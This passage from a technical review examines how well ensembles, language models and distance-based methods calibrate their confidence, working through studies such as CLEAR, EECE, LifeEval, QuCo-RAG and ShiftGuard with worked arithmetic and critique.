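Fitting the two constants took two seconds to 13 minutes on a CPU, while fine-tuning the models took 3,800 GPU hours. But the calibration sets were large, with 5,000 to 112,000 examples, and in the reduced versions of the tasks they were larger than the training sets. The test sets also came from the same sources as the calibration sets. The only evidence that JUCAL corrects confidence in sparse regions comes from artificial examples with one or two features, because the tests on real data didn't separate sparse regions from dense ones, which PIECE does.

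### CLEAR and Variance-Gated Ensembles

The idea of two constants appeared first in regression, where a model predicts a number. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, build the interval

prediction ± (γ_1 × aleatoric width + γ_2 × epistemic width)

The aleatoric width comes from a model of the prediction errors, and the epistemic width comes from the spread of an ensemble. The interval extends to each side by γ_1 times the aleatoric width plus γ_2 times the epistemic width. Suppose the aleatoric width is 1 everywhere, while the epistemic width is 0.1 in a dense region and 1 in a sparse one. With both constants at 1, the interval extends 1.1 to each side in the dense region and 2 in the sparse region. With γ_1 = 0.9 and γ_2 = 3, it extends 1.2 in the dense region and 3.9 in the sparse region.

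For each ratio of the two constants, CLEAR finds the narrowest intervals that still cover the required share of the calibration examples, such as 95%. It then picks the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, which penalises both wide intervals and missed values. On 17 datasets, CLEAR's intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those of two baselines that each calibrate only one kind of uncertainty, at the same target coverage. Regression is the easier case because intervals can be added together. JUCAL has to adjust the logits instead, since class probabilities can't be added this way.

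Gillis and colleagues take a different approach and weight each class by how consistently the members support it. Their gate for a class is

Γ = 1 − exp(−p̄ / (k · s)),

where p̄ is the class's average probability, s its standard deviation across members and k a constant for that class, learned in training. They multiply each member's probabilities by the gates and rescale them to sum to one.

The gate doesn't necessarily lower confidence when members disagree. With two classes, the standard deviation is the same for both, because their probabilities sum to 1. If k is also the same for both, the less likely class always gets the smaller gate. For the sparse input above, with k = 1, the gates are 0.97 and 0.56, and the confidence rises from 0.81 to 0.87. The results may differ if k is learned or if the members are trained together with the gate.

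Gillis and colleagues propose a separate score for deciding which predictions to trust. It compares the gap between the two leading classes with the members' disagreement about those classes. They report results competitive with established measures, with less computation. One of those measures compares every ordered pair of members, or 2,450 pairs for an ensemble of 50, while the computation for the new score grows in proportion to the number of members.

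### An error measure for the whole spread

Disagreement among an ensemble's members is supposed to measure missing knowledge. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a way to test this for two-class problems. The paper defines an ensemble as epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same set of predictions from the members, the share of positives equals the average of those predictions.

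Suppose an ensemble's two members give some inputs probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and an equal number of other inputs 0.4 and 1.0. The average is 0.7 for both groups. Ordinary calibration only requires 70% positives overall, so it can hold with 80% in the first group and 60% in the second. Epistemic calibration requires 70% in each. Measuring proximity bias refines calibration in the same way, but it groups inputs by proximity instead of by the members' spread.

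Hoarau restates the condition in terms of variance. An ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, for every set of member predictions, the variance of those predictions equals their mean squared difference from the true share of positives among inputs with that set. His expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) estimates the average absolute difference between the variance and the mean squared difference. It groups inputs with similar member predictions into bins, because exact matches are rare.

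This sounds like a test of whether the members disagree by the right amount, but an identity from Hoarau's own proof shows that it isn't:

E(r − φ)² = variance of φ + (r − m)²

Subtracting the variance from the expected squared error leaves (r − m)², the squared error of the average prediction. If r is 0.7, members at 0.6 and 0.8 have a variance and an expected squared error of 0.01. For members at 0.4 and 1.0, both values are 0.09, and for two members at 0.7, both are 0. All three ensembles pass, although their members disagree by different amounts. The spread determines which inputs the test groups together, but its size cancels out.

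The condition is still useful, because Hoarau proves that the spread of an epistemically calibrated ensemble adds no information about the label beyond the average. The plain average is then the best possible prediction from the members' outputs, so no fitted c_2 could improve on it. JUCAL's gains therefore suggest that most of the text ensembles were not epistemically calibrated.

Hoarau compared several methods on CIFAR-10, treating each class as a separate yes-or-no problem. The methods used features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units, and DropConnect, which switches off random weights, had an EECE between 0 and 0.01. Deep ensembles scored about 0.01 and random forests about 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression, which averages over many plausible sets of weights, had scored almost perfectly on artificial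 data that matched its assumptions. On CIFAR-10, it scored close to 0 on nine classes but 0.24 on trucks.

Binning may partly explain the random forest's result. If the EECE equalled the average of (r − m)², a value of 0.04 would mean a typical error of 0.2, but the forest's ordinary ECE was only 0.01 to 0.04. Suppose a bin contains one input with member predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 and another with 0.9 and 0.5, and the true share of positives is 0.7 for both. Each member averages 0.7 over the bin, so the measured squared error is 0. The average variance is 0.04, so the EECE is 0.04 even though the average prediction is exactly right. With 100 trees and only 100 bins, it is hard to avoid mixing such inputs in the same bin.

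The same problem affects three methods based on distances or neighbours, including Denœux's rule, which had EECEs between 0.05 and 0.15. They have no ensemble members, so Hoarau drew random predictions around their outputs. He included them only as illustrations, and their scores shouldn't count against distance-based methods.

### Errors that all members share

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every member makes. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, build a general argument on this point, and the ICML machine-learning conference listed *Position* among its 2026 papers. They start from a standard decomposition:

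expected loss = noise + bias + variance

Bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training sets and training runs, and variance is the spread of predictions around that average. Both are forms of epistemic uncertainty because they come from imperfect knowledge. An ensemble's disagreement can at best measure the variance.

In regression, the missing part turns up under the wrong name. Many networks predict a value f̂(x) together with a noise variance. If the true value is f(x) and the true noise variance is σ²(x), training pushes the predicted noise variance towards

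σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

Suppose the true value is 1.0 with a noise variance of 0.01, and every member predicts 0.4. The members then learn a noise variance of 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37. The ensemble's estimated noise is high and its epistemic uncertainty is zero, although almost all of the error comes from a poor fit.

Jiménez and colleagues fitted a deep ensemble of ten networks to an artificial curve that oscillates quickly where there is little noise and is smooth where there is a lot. The ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. It estimated high noise there, and its networks disagreed little. More data made the ensemble more certain without correcting the error.

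Their second argument is that disagreement misses part of the variance too. All members of a deep ensemble use the same training set, so their spread shows the effect of random starting weights but not of having collected a different sample. To measure both effects, they trained networks on 20 fresh datasets, with 10 random starts for each. The average variances were:

| Method | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
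|---|---|---|
| Reference (fresh datasets and starts) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |

Bootstrapping did no better than varying the starting weights, although it should imitate the effect of fresh datasets. With five times as much data, the reference fell by two thirds, but the dropout estimate hardly changed.

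Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds, but their own results don't support this for every method. With 100 examples, three approximations to Bayesian networks gave variances of 0.079, 2.1 and 4.2, all above the reference of 0.041. The researchers attribute the high values to a failure to learn the data.

These experiments all concern regression, but shared errors are at least as serious for a classifier. If every member gives "benign" a probability of 0.95 for a kind of scan that is malignant half the time, the entropy split gives an aleatoric part of 0.20 and an epistemic part of 0, so neither part reflects the error. This can happen when all the members have learned to ignore the same feature, or when one hospital's labelling mistakes are in every member's training data. JUCAL can't correct the error through c_2, because c_2 scales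 the members' disagreement, which is zero here.

Hoarau replies that his results complement this argument. Jiménez and colleagues define bias as a gap from the true probability at each individual input, which nobody can measure with one label per input. Hoarau averages over inputs with the same member predictions, so he can measure the average gap. If all members give 0.95 and only half of those predictions are right, the EECE will show this gap.

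The reply works for shared errors in the same direction. But all the members may give the same confidence in a dense region, where it is too low, and in a sparse region, where it is too high. These errors can then cancel in the EECE, as they do in the ECE. A correction that uses proximity could still tell the two regions apart.

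## Language models whose training data cannot be searched

Chatbot users usually can't look up a question's neighbours in the training data. Developers rarely publish a language model's training text, and a published collection can contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

The answers are also free text. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same but are different strings, so the probability of one string isn't the model's confidence in the answer. Similar questions can differ a lot in difficulty. "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Palau?" differ by one word, but far more text mentions the first capital.

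When researchers cannot search a model's training data, they often search a set of past questions for which they have checked the model's answers. They can then see how well the model did on the questions most similar to a new one, but this is only indirectly related to how much similar text it trained on.

### How overconfident language models are

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state a probability that each answer was correct. Averages over the models, in percent:

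| Test | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law-school exam | 84 | 59 |
| Judging whether a given answer is true | 69 | 52 |
| True-or-false trivia | 92 | 82 |
| Predicting lifespans | 61 | 53 |
| Science questions | 91 | 96 |
| Reading comprehension | 82 | 94 |

(In the second row, "accuracy" is the share of the given answers that were true.)

Michael and colleagues report an overall confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Weighting the six tests equally gives a confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 73%, so the gap depends on the mix of questions. It also depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with a confidence of 86%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 97% of the time with a confidence of 98%.

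The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. The lifespan test, LifeEval, varies the difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model predicts the age at death and states the probability that this prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Official life tables give the true probability. For a margin of one year, the average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they were 81% and 92%.

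The uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, because nobody can reliably predict a death to within a year, even after studying many life tables. Sparse training data therefore explains little of this overconfidence. The models lowered their confidence for harder questions, but not by enough.

Models trained to reason step by step were better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for ordinary chat models. Some of them may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pattern of over- and underconfidence remained in answers without such signs, but these two models gave only 45 and 35 such answers.

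### When sampled answers are calibrated

One can measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, instead of asking it for a number. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the confidence in "Paris" is 0.70. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where that answer has a confidence of 0.70, and likewise at every other confidence level.

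They argue that ordinary training on text can produce this kind of calibration without aiming for it. Suppose a model's most common answer has a confidence of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. With two possible answers, lowering the confidence to 0.6 would reduce the average NLL from 0.696 to 0.673. Training a model to minimise the NLL should produce such a simple improvement. But the model writes one token at a time, so to make the change it must be able to estimate how likely each answer is before it starts writing.

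The argument therefore applies to base models, trained only to predict text, on questions like those in their training data. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on human preferences or other rewards, because that training doesn't minimise the negative log-likelihood. It also doesn't cover long reasoning, where the model can't predict its final answer in advance.

In over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with less than a billion parameters. Many models with further training were overconfident. In one model family, a version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on preferences did not. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50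 attempts at a problem gave a different answer.

The further training that chatbots usually receive can break this calibration. The experiments also measured only the average for each dataset, so errors on common and rare topics could cancel out. In principle, the same argument would also rule out errors on rare topics if the model can recognise a topic as rare and correct for it, but Nakkiran and colleagues did not test this.

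### Counting matches in open corpora

A few developers do publish their training text, and an index called a suffix array can count in milliseconds how often a phrase occurs in it. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, built such an index for the 1.3 trillion training tokens of the RedPajama models. They counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from questions and answers occur in that text, and tested whether the counts help predict wrong answers.

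The counts were weak predictors on their own. For open questions, counts from the question had an AUROC of about 0.6, and the model's average log-probability for its answer did better. Adding counts to the log-probability raised the accuracy of a small decision tree from 77.3% to 78.1% on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and from 71.2% to 72.8% on questions about a given passage.

The measured gain was much larger on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.7%. But the published accuracies for this test are all multiples of 1/165, apart from rounding, which suggests five test runs of only 33 questions each. One of the count-based trees also worked partly by detecting cases where the model had printed "Q:" instead of an answer. Detecting this formatting failure is useful, but it doesn't identify a gap in the training data.

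Exact matches are a poor measure of coverage because a model can know a topic well without having seen a particular wording. In Natural Questions, 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences never occur in the 1.3-trillion-token corpus. Many of these are ordinary phrases, such as "asked king to send him".

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, count names instead, which vary less in wording. Their system uses the 4 trillion tokens behind the OLMo-2 models to decide when a model should look something up in Wikipedia:

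1. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the names in the question occur. If the average is below 1,000, it retrieves documents first.
2. After each sentence, a small model extracts the claims, such as a film and its director. If the two names never occur within the same 1,000 tokens, the system retrieves documents and has the sentence rewritten.

The second step provides stronger evidence against an answer than for it. If a film and a person never appear together, the model had little basis for linking them. But if they do appear together, the person may have acted in the film rather than directed it.

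With the largest OLMo-2 model, the system answered 46.8% of one set of multi-step questions correctly. The model alone answered 33.3% correctly, compared with 37.4% when it searched once before answering and 34.6% when it searched after every sentence. More searching therefore can't explain the gain, but better search terms might, because the system searches for the name and relation in the doubtful claim, whereas the every-sentence method searches for the whole last sentence. A fair test of the counts would use the same search terms with a different trigger.

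The OLMo-2 text also worked as a stand-in for closed training data, presumably because large web collections overlap. Using it raised GPT-5-chat's score on the same questions by 8.7 percentage points. All these gains are in accuracy. Min and colleagues use the counts to make a yes-or-no decision, not to estimate a probability, so their results don't show whether counts improve calibration.

### Distance in a model's hidden states

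For a model with a narrow task, the reference set can be the data used to adapt it. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles. They averaged its internal vectors over the tokens of a text and computed the Mahalanobis distance to 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Because some texts are far from everything, they subtracted the distance to a broad collection of web text:

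relative distance = distance to the task's data − distance to general text

A text with distances of 120 and 150 scores −30 and counts as familiar. One with distances of 120 and 100 scores +20 and counts as unfamiliar, although both texts are equally far from the BBC articles.

The relative distance of the model's summaries distinguished CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.958. Perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own words low probability, had an AUROC of 0.424, meaning it had a slight tendency to be lower for the unfamiliar articles than for the BBC ones.

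Spotting a new source is easier than predicting a bad summary. Ren and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none:

| Score | BBC articles only | All sources together |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of both ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Within familiar data, distance carried almost no information about quality. It helped only when the inputs came from several sources.

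In a translation test, none of the distance scores flagged legal texts as unfamiliar (the relative distance had an AUROC of at most 0.39). But the model translated legal texts better than texts from any other new source, so high confidence in its legal translations was appropriate.

General-purpose chatbots have no such narrow dataset. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) note that a model would do badly on parts of its pretraining text even if all of it were available. They therefore measure distance only to the internal vectors of tokens from answers that were correct or good enough. On two datasets, leaving out the bad answers improved the ranking score described below by 0.2 to 0.3.

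Earlier methods averaged the vectors over a whole answer before measuring the distance, and in most of these tests they ranked answers no better than chance. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead measure a distance for each token at every layer and average over the tokens. They compress the results for all layers to ten numbers, then fit a linear regression that predicts answer quality from those numbers and the probability of the whole answer. Their method adds 5% to 8% to the running time, while methods that sample several answers add 315% to 700%.

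Their ranking score is 0 if rejecting the most uncertain answers helps no more than rejecting random ones, and 1 if the order is perfect. Some results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Answer probability alone | With distances, fitted on the same dataset | With distances, fitted on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 |
| Medical questions | 0.297 | 0.466 | 0.304 |
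| Questions that invite misconceptions | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 0.452 | 0.383 | 0.207 |

The distances are very useful on the exams, even when the regression was fitted without similar questions. But on the last two tests, a regression fitted on other datasets does worse than ignoring the distances. A second version, which combines the two scores with a separate rule, does better on those tests, scoring 0.283 and 0.413. All these scores measure ranking, so calibration remains untested.

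The choice of distance may also limit the results. *Rainproof* (2022) found that the internal vectors of translation models form several clusters, which a single Gaussian describes badly. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) uses two Gaussians, one for tokens from correct answers and one for those from wrong answers. A trained calibrator combines the model's raw confidence with the distances to both Gaussians, so it can lower confidence when an answer resembles past mistakes.

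### Learning from past questions

Users of many commercial models can't see the internal vectors either. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, August 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of questions and answers. The method resembles kNN-UE, but its neighbours are past questions instead of training examples.

The method starts from a set of questions with checked answers, which a company would normally have from testing the model anyway. One part becomes the reference set and another trains a classifier. For each new question, a separate model turns the text into a vector, and a search finds the 20 reference questions with the highest cosine similarity. The classifier then receives:

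- one or more existing uncertainty scores, such as the model's stated confidence
- whether the model answered each of the 20 neighbours correctly, with the mean and standard deviation
- the similarity of each neighbour, again with the mean and standard deviation

If the model got 14 of the 20 neighbours right, for example, the mean is 0.70. The classifier, a logistic regression or a random forest, learns to predict whether the new answer is correct. It outputs a probability, which temperature scaling can then adjust.

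Mbacke and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-4.1 on four datasets of 4,326 to 10,000 questions. The "sampling scores" in the table measure how much 20 extra answers to the same question differ in meaning. Results for the largest model, with the AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers before the slash and the ECE in percent after it:

| Questions | Stated confidence | After temperature scaling | With neighbours | With neighbours and sampling scores |
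|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.743 / 6.9 | 0.743 / 2.3 | 0.747 / 3.6 | 0.770 / 2.4 |
| Google searches | 0.715 / 32.2 | 0.715 / 1.6 | 0.735 / 2.5 | 0.774 / 2.9 |
| Science | 0.895 / 2.1 | 0.895 / 0.8 | 0.894 / 0.9 | 0.911 / 0.8 |
| Hard facts (SimpleQA) | 0.632 / 32.5 | 0.632 / 18.3 | 0.667 / 8.8 | 0.782 / 4.0 |

The full method ranks answers better than stated confidence in every row, but the neighbours contribute little of the improvement. Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, adding neighbours to the stated confidence raised the AUROC by 0.015 on average. Adding the sampling scores raised it by another 0.057. The study didn't test the sampling scores without neighbours, so the neighbours may add even less once those scores are available.

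Calibration improved less consistently than ranking. The full method had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in six of the 12 combinations, a higher one in five and the same in one. Its clearest advantage was on SimpleQA, but that may not be due to the neighbours. With only two outcomes, right and wrong, no temperature can lower a stated 80% below 50%, even if the model is right only 40% of the time. A logistic regression on the stated confidence alone could do so because, like Platt scaling, it has an offset. Mbacke and colleagues did not compare their method with such a regression.

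The random forest usually ranked answers slightly better than logistic regression on the first three datasets, but slightly worse on SimpleQA for every model. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. On the science questions, Llama 4 Maverick's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.853, higher than the random forest's 0.842 and logistic regression's 0.817. Mbacke and colleagues recommend choosing the classifier separately for each task.

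### Questions without a close match

A search for 20 neighbours always returns 20 questions, even if none of them resembles the new one. The classifier still uses their record, even though it then provides little information about the new answer. Mbacke and colleagues list the need for usable neighbours as a limitation.

Logistic regression handles this case badly because it adds up its inputs. Suppose it has learned

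score = −3 + 3 × (share of neighbours answered correctly) + 2 × (average similarity)

and converts the score to a probability with the usual S-shaped curve:

| Average similarity | 90% of neighbours correct | 20% of neighbours correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Low similarity reduces the confidence, but the neighbours' record counts as much as it does at high similarity. In both rows, the better record multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about eight. At a similarity of 0.3, the neighbours may be about something else, so their record should hardly matter.

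A random forest can learn to ignore the record when similarity is low, but only if its training questions include such cases. In these tests, the training and reference questions came from the same dataset, so probably few training questions lacked a close match.

Methods based on hidden states have a related problem. Unlike Density-Aware Calibration, the regression of Vazhentsev and colleagues can raise confidence as distance increases, and the relationship it learns from one kind of question may be wrong for another. This could partly explain its poor results on new datasets.

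A simple safeguard would be to move the confidence estimate from the model's accuracy on the nearest reference questions towards its overall accuracy as similarity falls. If the model is right on 90% of the 20 nearest questions and 60% of all reference questions, giving the nearest a weight of 0.1 when they are distant produces an estimate of 0.63, while a weight of 0.9 when they are close produces 0.87. The weights would have to be set using questions without a close match, for example by removing a whole topic from the reference set and testing on it. Even then, 60% is a sensible default only if unmatched questions are about as hard as the rest.

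## Tests of whether distance adds to a classifier's own scores

A classifier computes its logits anyway, whereas a distance to the training data takes stored examples and usually a search. The extra work is worthwhile only if the distance carries information about errors that the logits lack. The evidence on this is easy to misread, because researchers judge such scores on three different tasks:

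- **Calibration:** does a confidence of 0.8 mean that 80% of the predictions are right?
- **Error ranking:** do wrong predictions get lower confidence than correct ones?
- **Out-of-distribution detection:** do unfamiliar inputs get lower confidence than familiar ones?

Suppose a classifier labels 100 scans from an old scanner and 100 from a new one, and gets 80 right in each group. Three ways of assigning confidence to these predictions can be compared using two AUROCs. One measures how well the confidence separates wrong predictions from correct ones, and the other measures how well it separates new scans from old ones.

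| Confidence | ECE | AUROC, errors | AUROC, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for every scan | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 if the prediction is right, 0.98 if it is wrong | 0.19 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 for old scans, 0.60 for new ones | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is perfect at one task and fails at the other two. The last row behaves like a distance that responds only to the scanner. It detects every new scan, but the scanner doesn't affect accuracy, so lowering confidence on those scans is a mistake.

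Something close to this happens with real medical images. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without annotations, then tested them on images with and without these additions. They compared 16 scores on two of the three tasks. Some of the AUROCs for a ResNet-18, averaged over five training runs:

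| Score | Skin, unfamiliar images | Skin, errors | Breast, unfamiliar images | Breast, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Confidence of a deep ensemble | 0.499 | 0.642 | 0.560 | 0.664 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |

Distance detected the rulers and annotations much better than confidence did, but it was nearly useless for finding errors on breast images. On skin images, the two differed little in how well they ranked errors, and there were only about 390 test images. Confidence failed to detect the rulers partly because a ruler can raise it. Anthony and Kamnitsas erased the rulers and annotations from 478 images by hand and found that some predictions had been correct only with them present.

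They recommend rejecting images first by distance and then by confidence. The predictions that passed both filters were the most trustworthy. But two filters reject more images than one, and a single stricter confidence threshold might also have raised accuracy.

### ShiftGuard

In November 2026, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) directly tested whether a distance improves on two scores that need only the softmax output, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Gogulapati used each image for only one purpose: 45,000 to train the network, 2,000 to select the best training epoch, 1,000 to compute the class centres for the distance, 1,000 to fit the combined scores, 1,000 to set the acceptance thresholds and 10,000 as the test set. The network classified 92.92% of the test images correctly and got 708 wrong.

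The five scores were the softmax confidence, the entropy of the class probabilities, a distance, and two logistic regressions that predict errors, one from confidence and entropy and the other from all three. Gogulapati put the 512 features on a common scale and averaged them over the correctly classified reference images of each class to get the class's centre. The distance is the root-mean-square difference between an input's features and the centre of its predicted class.

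In the table, certified coverage is the share of test images that a rule accepts when the calibration images show that its error rate is at most 5%. The last three columns use different numbers of calibration images.

| Score | AUROC, errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted | Certified coverage, 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.9230 | 8 | 70.79% | 80.36% | 84.80% |
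| Entropy | 0.9233 | 8 | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% |
| Distance | 0.8224 | 48 | none | none | 61.96% |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.9235 | 8 | 70.84% | 80.55% | 84.79% |
| All three | 0.8814 | 34 | none | 67.67% | 80.61% |

Adding the distance made error ranking worse. Gogulapati resampled the test images 2,000 times and found that it lowered AUROC by 0.042, with a 95% interval from 0.035 to 0.049. Most of the loss came from the predictions that the combined score rated most reliable. When 90% of the images were accepted, they included 281 errors with entropy and 286 with the three-signal score.

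Calibration, by contrast, was slightly better with the distance included. As estimates of the probability of an error, the three-signal scores had an ECE of 1.9%, compared with 2.6% for confidence and entropy alone. The difference is small and rests on few errors, but anyone who looked only at ECE would have concluded that the distance was worth adding.

The certificates work as follows. If a rule accepts m calibration images and k of them are wrong, the upper bound U on its true error rate solves

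P(at most k errors among m images, if the error rate is U) = 0.05 / 315

There were 315 rules (five scores, 21 thresholds each and three sizes of calibration set), and dividing the allowed 5% chance of failure by 315 makes all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability. With 1,000 calibration images, the chosen entropy rule accepted 846 and made 15 errors (1.8%), and the upper bound on its error rate was 4.03%.

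The formula is strict with only 250 images, because a rule must accept at least 171 without an error to get its bound below 5%, and a single error raises that minimum to 220. The entropy rule accepted about 71% of images, so it must have passed with no errors. Judging by its test results, the chance of that was about one in three, compared with about 6% for the three-signal score at the same coverage. The failure to certify anything with 250 images was therefore partly bad luck, and the four-point gap with 1,000 images is a better measure of how much adding distance hurt.

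Gogulapati acknowledges the experiment's limits. It covers one training run, one dataset and one network, and despite its name it includes no distribution shift, where a distance should help most. The distance is also simple, with a single centre for each class, and the experiment does not test nearest neighbours or the Mahalanobis distance.

The way the signals were combined may matter as much as the distance itself. The average confidence was 0.981 with a standard deviation of 0.074, so confidences of 0.9999 and 0.995 differ by only 0.07 standard deviations. A logistic regression hardly separates them, although the second prediction may be far more likely to be wrong. A change of one standard deviation in distance moves the fitted score by 0.59, enough to reorder thousands of confident predictions. Gogulapati offers this crowding of confidences near 1 as an untested explanation. Converting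 the two example confidences to log-odds would separate them clearly, at 9.2 and 5.3.

### Distances to past successes and past errors

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, got the opposite result using a different distance and a different classifier score. Their score is the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits. With two classes, this margin equals the log-odds of the confidence.

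They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about choosing between two hypotheses. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. Among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, the one that lets through the fewest wrong ones accepts an input when

p_c(x) / p_w(x)

exceeds a threshold. ProCal uses the same ratio, but for pairs of confidence and proximity. An ordinary nearest-neighbour distance estimates neither density, because it mixes training examples that the classifier got right with those it got wrong. Heng and Soh separate the two groups and compute

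score = log(distance to wrong examples) − log(distance to correct examples),

averaging the logarithms over several neighbours in each group. If the correct examples are 0.2 away and the wrong ones 0.6, the score is 1.10. If the wrong ones are only 0.1 away, it is −0.69. An ordinary distance would treat the second input as the more familiar of the two.

They tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, and EVA, a classifier trained with ImageNet labels, on ImageNet and three shifted versions. The measure is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over every possible number of accepted predictions. In percent, where lower is better:

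| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 8.43 | 5.43 |
| Ordinary nearest-neighbour distance | 9.83 | 5.56 |
| Logit margin | 5.67 | 4.11 |
| Distances to correct and wrong examples | 5.89 | 4.31 |
| The same distances plus the logit margin | 5.01 | 4.00 |

The ordinary distance does worse than confidence here too, so the two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. The distances help once they distinguish past errors from past successes. For EVA, a Mahalanobis version of the combined score did slightly better still, at 3.86%.

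Part of CLIP's gain may come from the labels. CLIP classifies ImageNet photographs without having trained on ImageNet's labels, so the stored examples add information it lacked. EVA did train on those labels, and its gain is smaller. The gain also shrinks with fewer labelled examples. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, CLIP's logit margin alone scored 4.83%. Adding the distances lowered this to 3.98% with all the stored examples, 4.58% with 1% of them and 4.81% with 0.1%. These results also measure error ranking, and Heng and Soh do not address calibration.

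### Independent comparisons under distribution shift

The inventors of a method choose its tests, so comparisons by others deserve more weight. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest one that includes both a neighbour method and ensembles, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a different mammography scanner, a different stain on tissue slides or wildlife cameras in new places. Earlier tests of Density-Aware Calibration (DAC) had mostly used artificial noise and blur.

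DAC improved calibration substantially on the mammograms, worsened it on the tissue slides when combined with two of the post-hoc methods, and made little difference on three other datasets. The comparison gives users no way to predict which of these results to expect.

For single networks, a simpler change worked better. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, such as stripes, to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. Temperature scaling fitted this way was the most consistent method under shift, even on medical images, which look nothing like the textures. A single higher temperature lowers confidence everywhere, which helps when accuracy has dropped, but it often made calibration worse on familiar data, where accuracy hadn't dropped.

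With every post-hoc method, averaging three networks improved calibration under shift. Calibrating each member before averaging gave lower errors on shifted data, while calibrating the average usually gave lower errors on familiar data. This fits the earlier arithmetic for ensembles, in which calibrated members produce an underconfident average, and that underconfidence is useful when accuracy falls. Ensembles of networks that started from large pretrained models gave the best results overall. Adding textures to the calibration set often made ensembles worse under shift, perhaps because they were already underconfident enough.

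Gillis and Trappenberg reach a similar ranking in their survey. They rate deep ensembles as the gold standard and give some distance-aware single networks a top rating for detecting unfamiliar inputs with little compute. The top rating is for detection, so it doesn't contradict DAC's mixed results for calibration.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026) compared prediction intervals from 12 regression methods, including Gaussian processes and ensembles, on seven engineering datasets. The hardest tests required predictions outside the training conditions, such as the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. In these tests, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 40% to 75% of the time, depending on the method.

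Ensembles gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, but the intervals were too narrow. Gaussian processes, whose variance grows with distance from the training data, sometimes covered every value, but with intervals twice as wide as the target's whole range. Changing only the kernel raised or lowered their coverage by up to 47 percentage points. Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference between the methods' ranks under hard shift, though with seven datasets they could detect only large, consistent differences.

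### Uncertainty in the tails of known distributions

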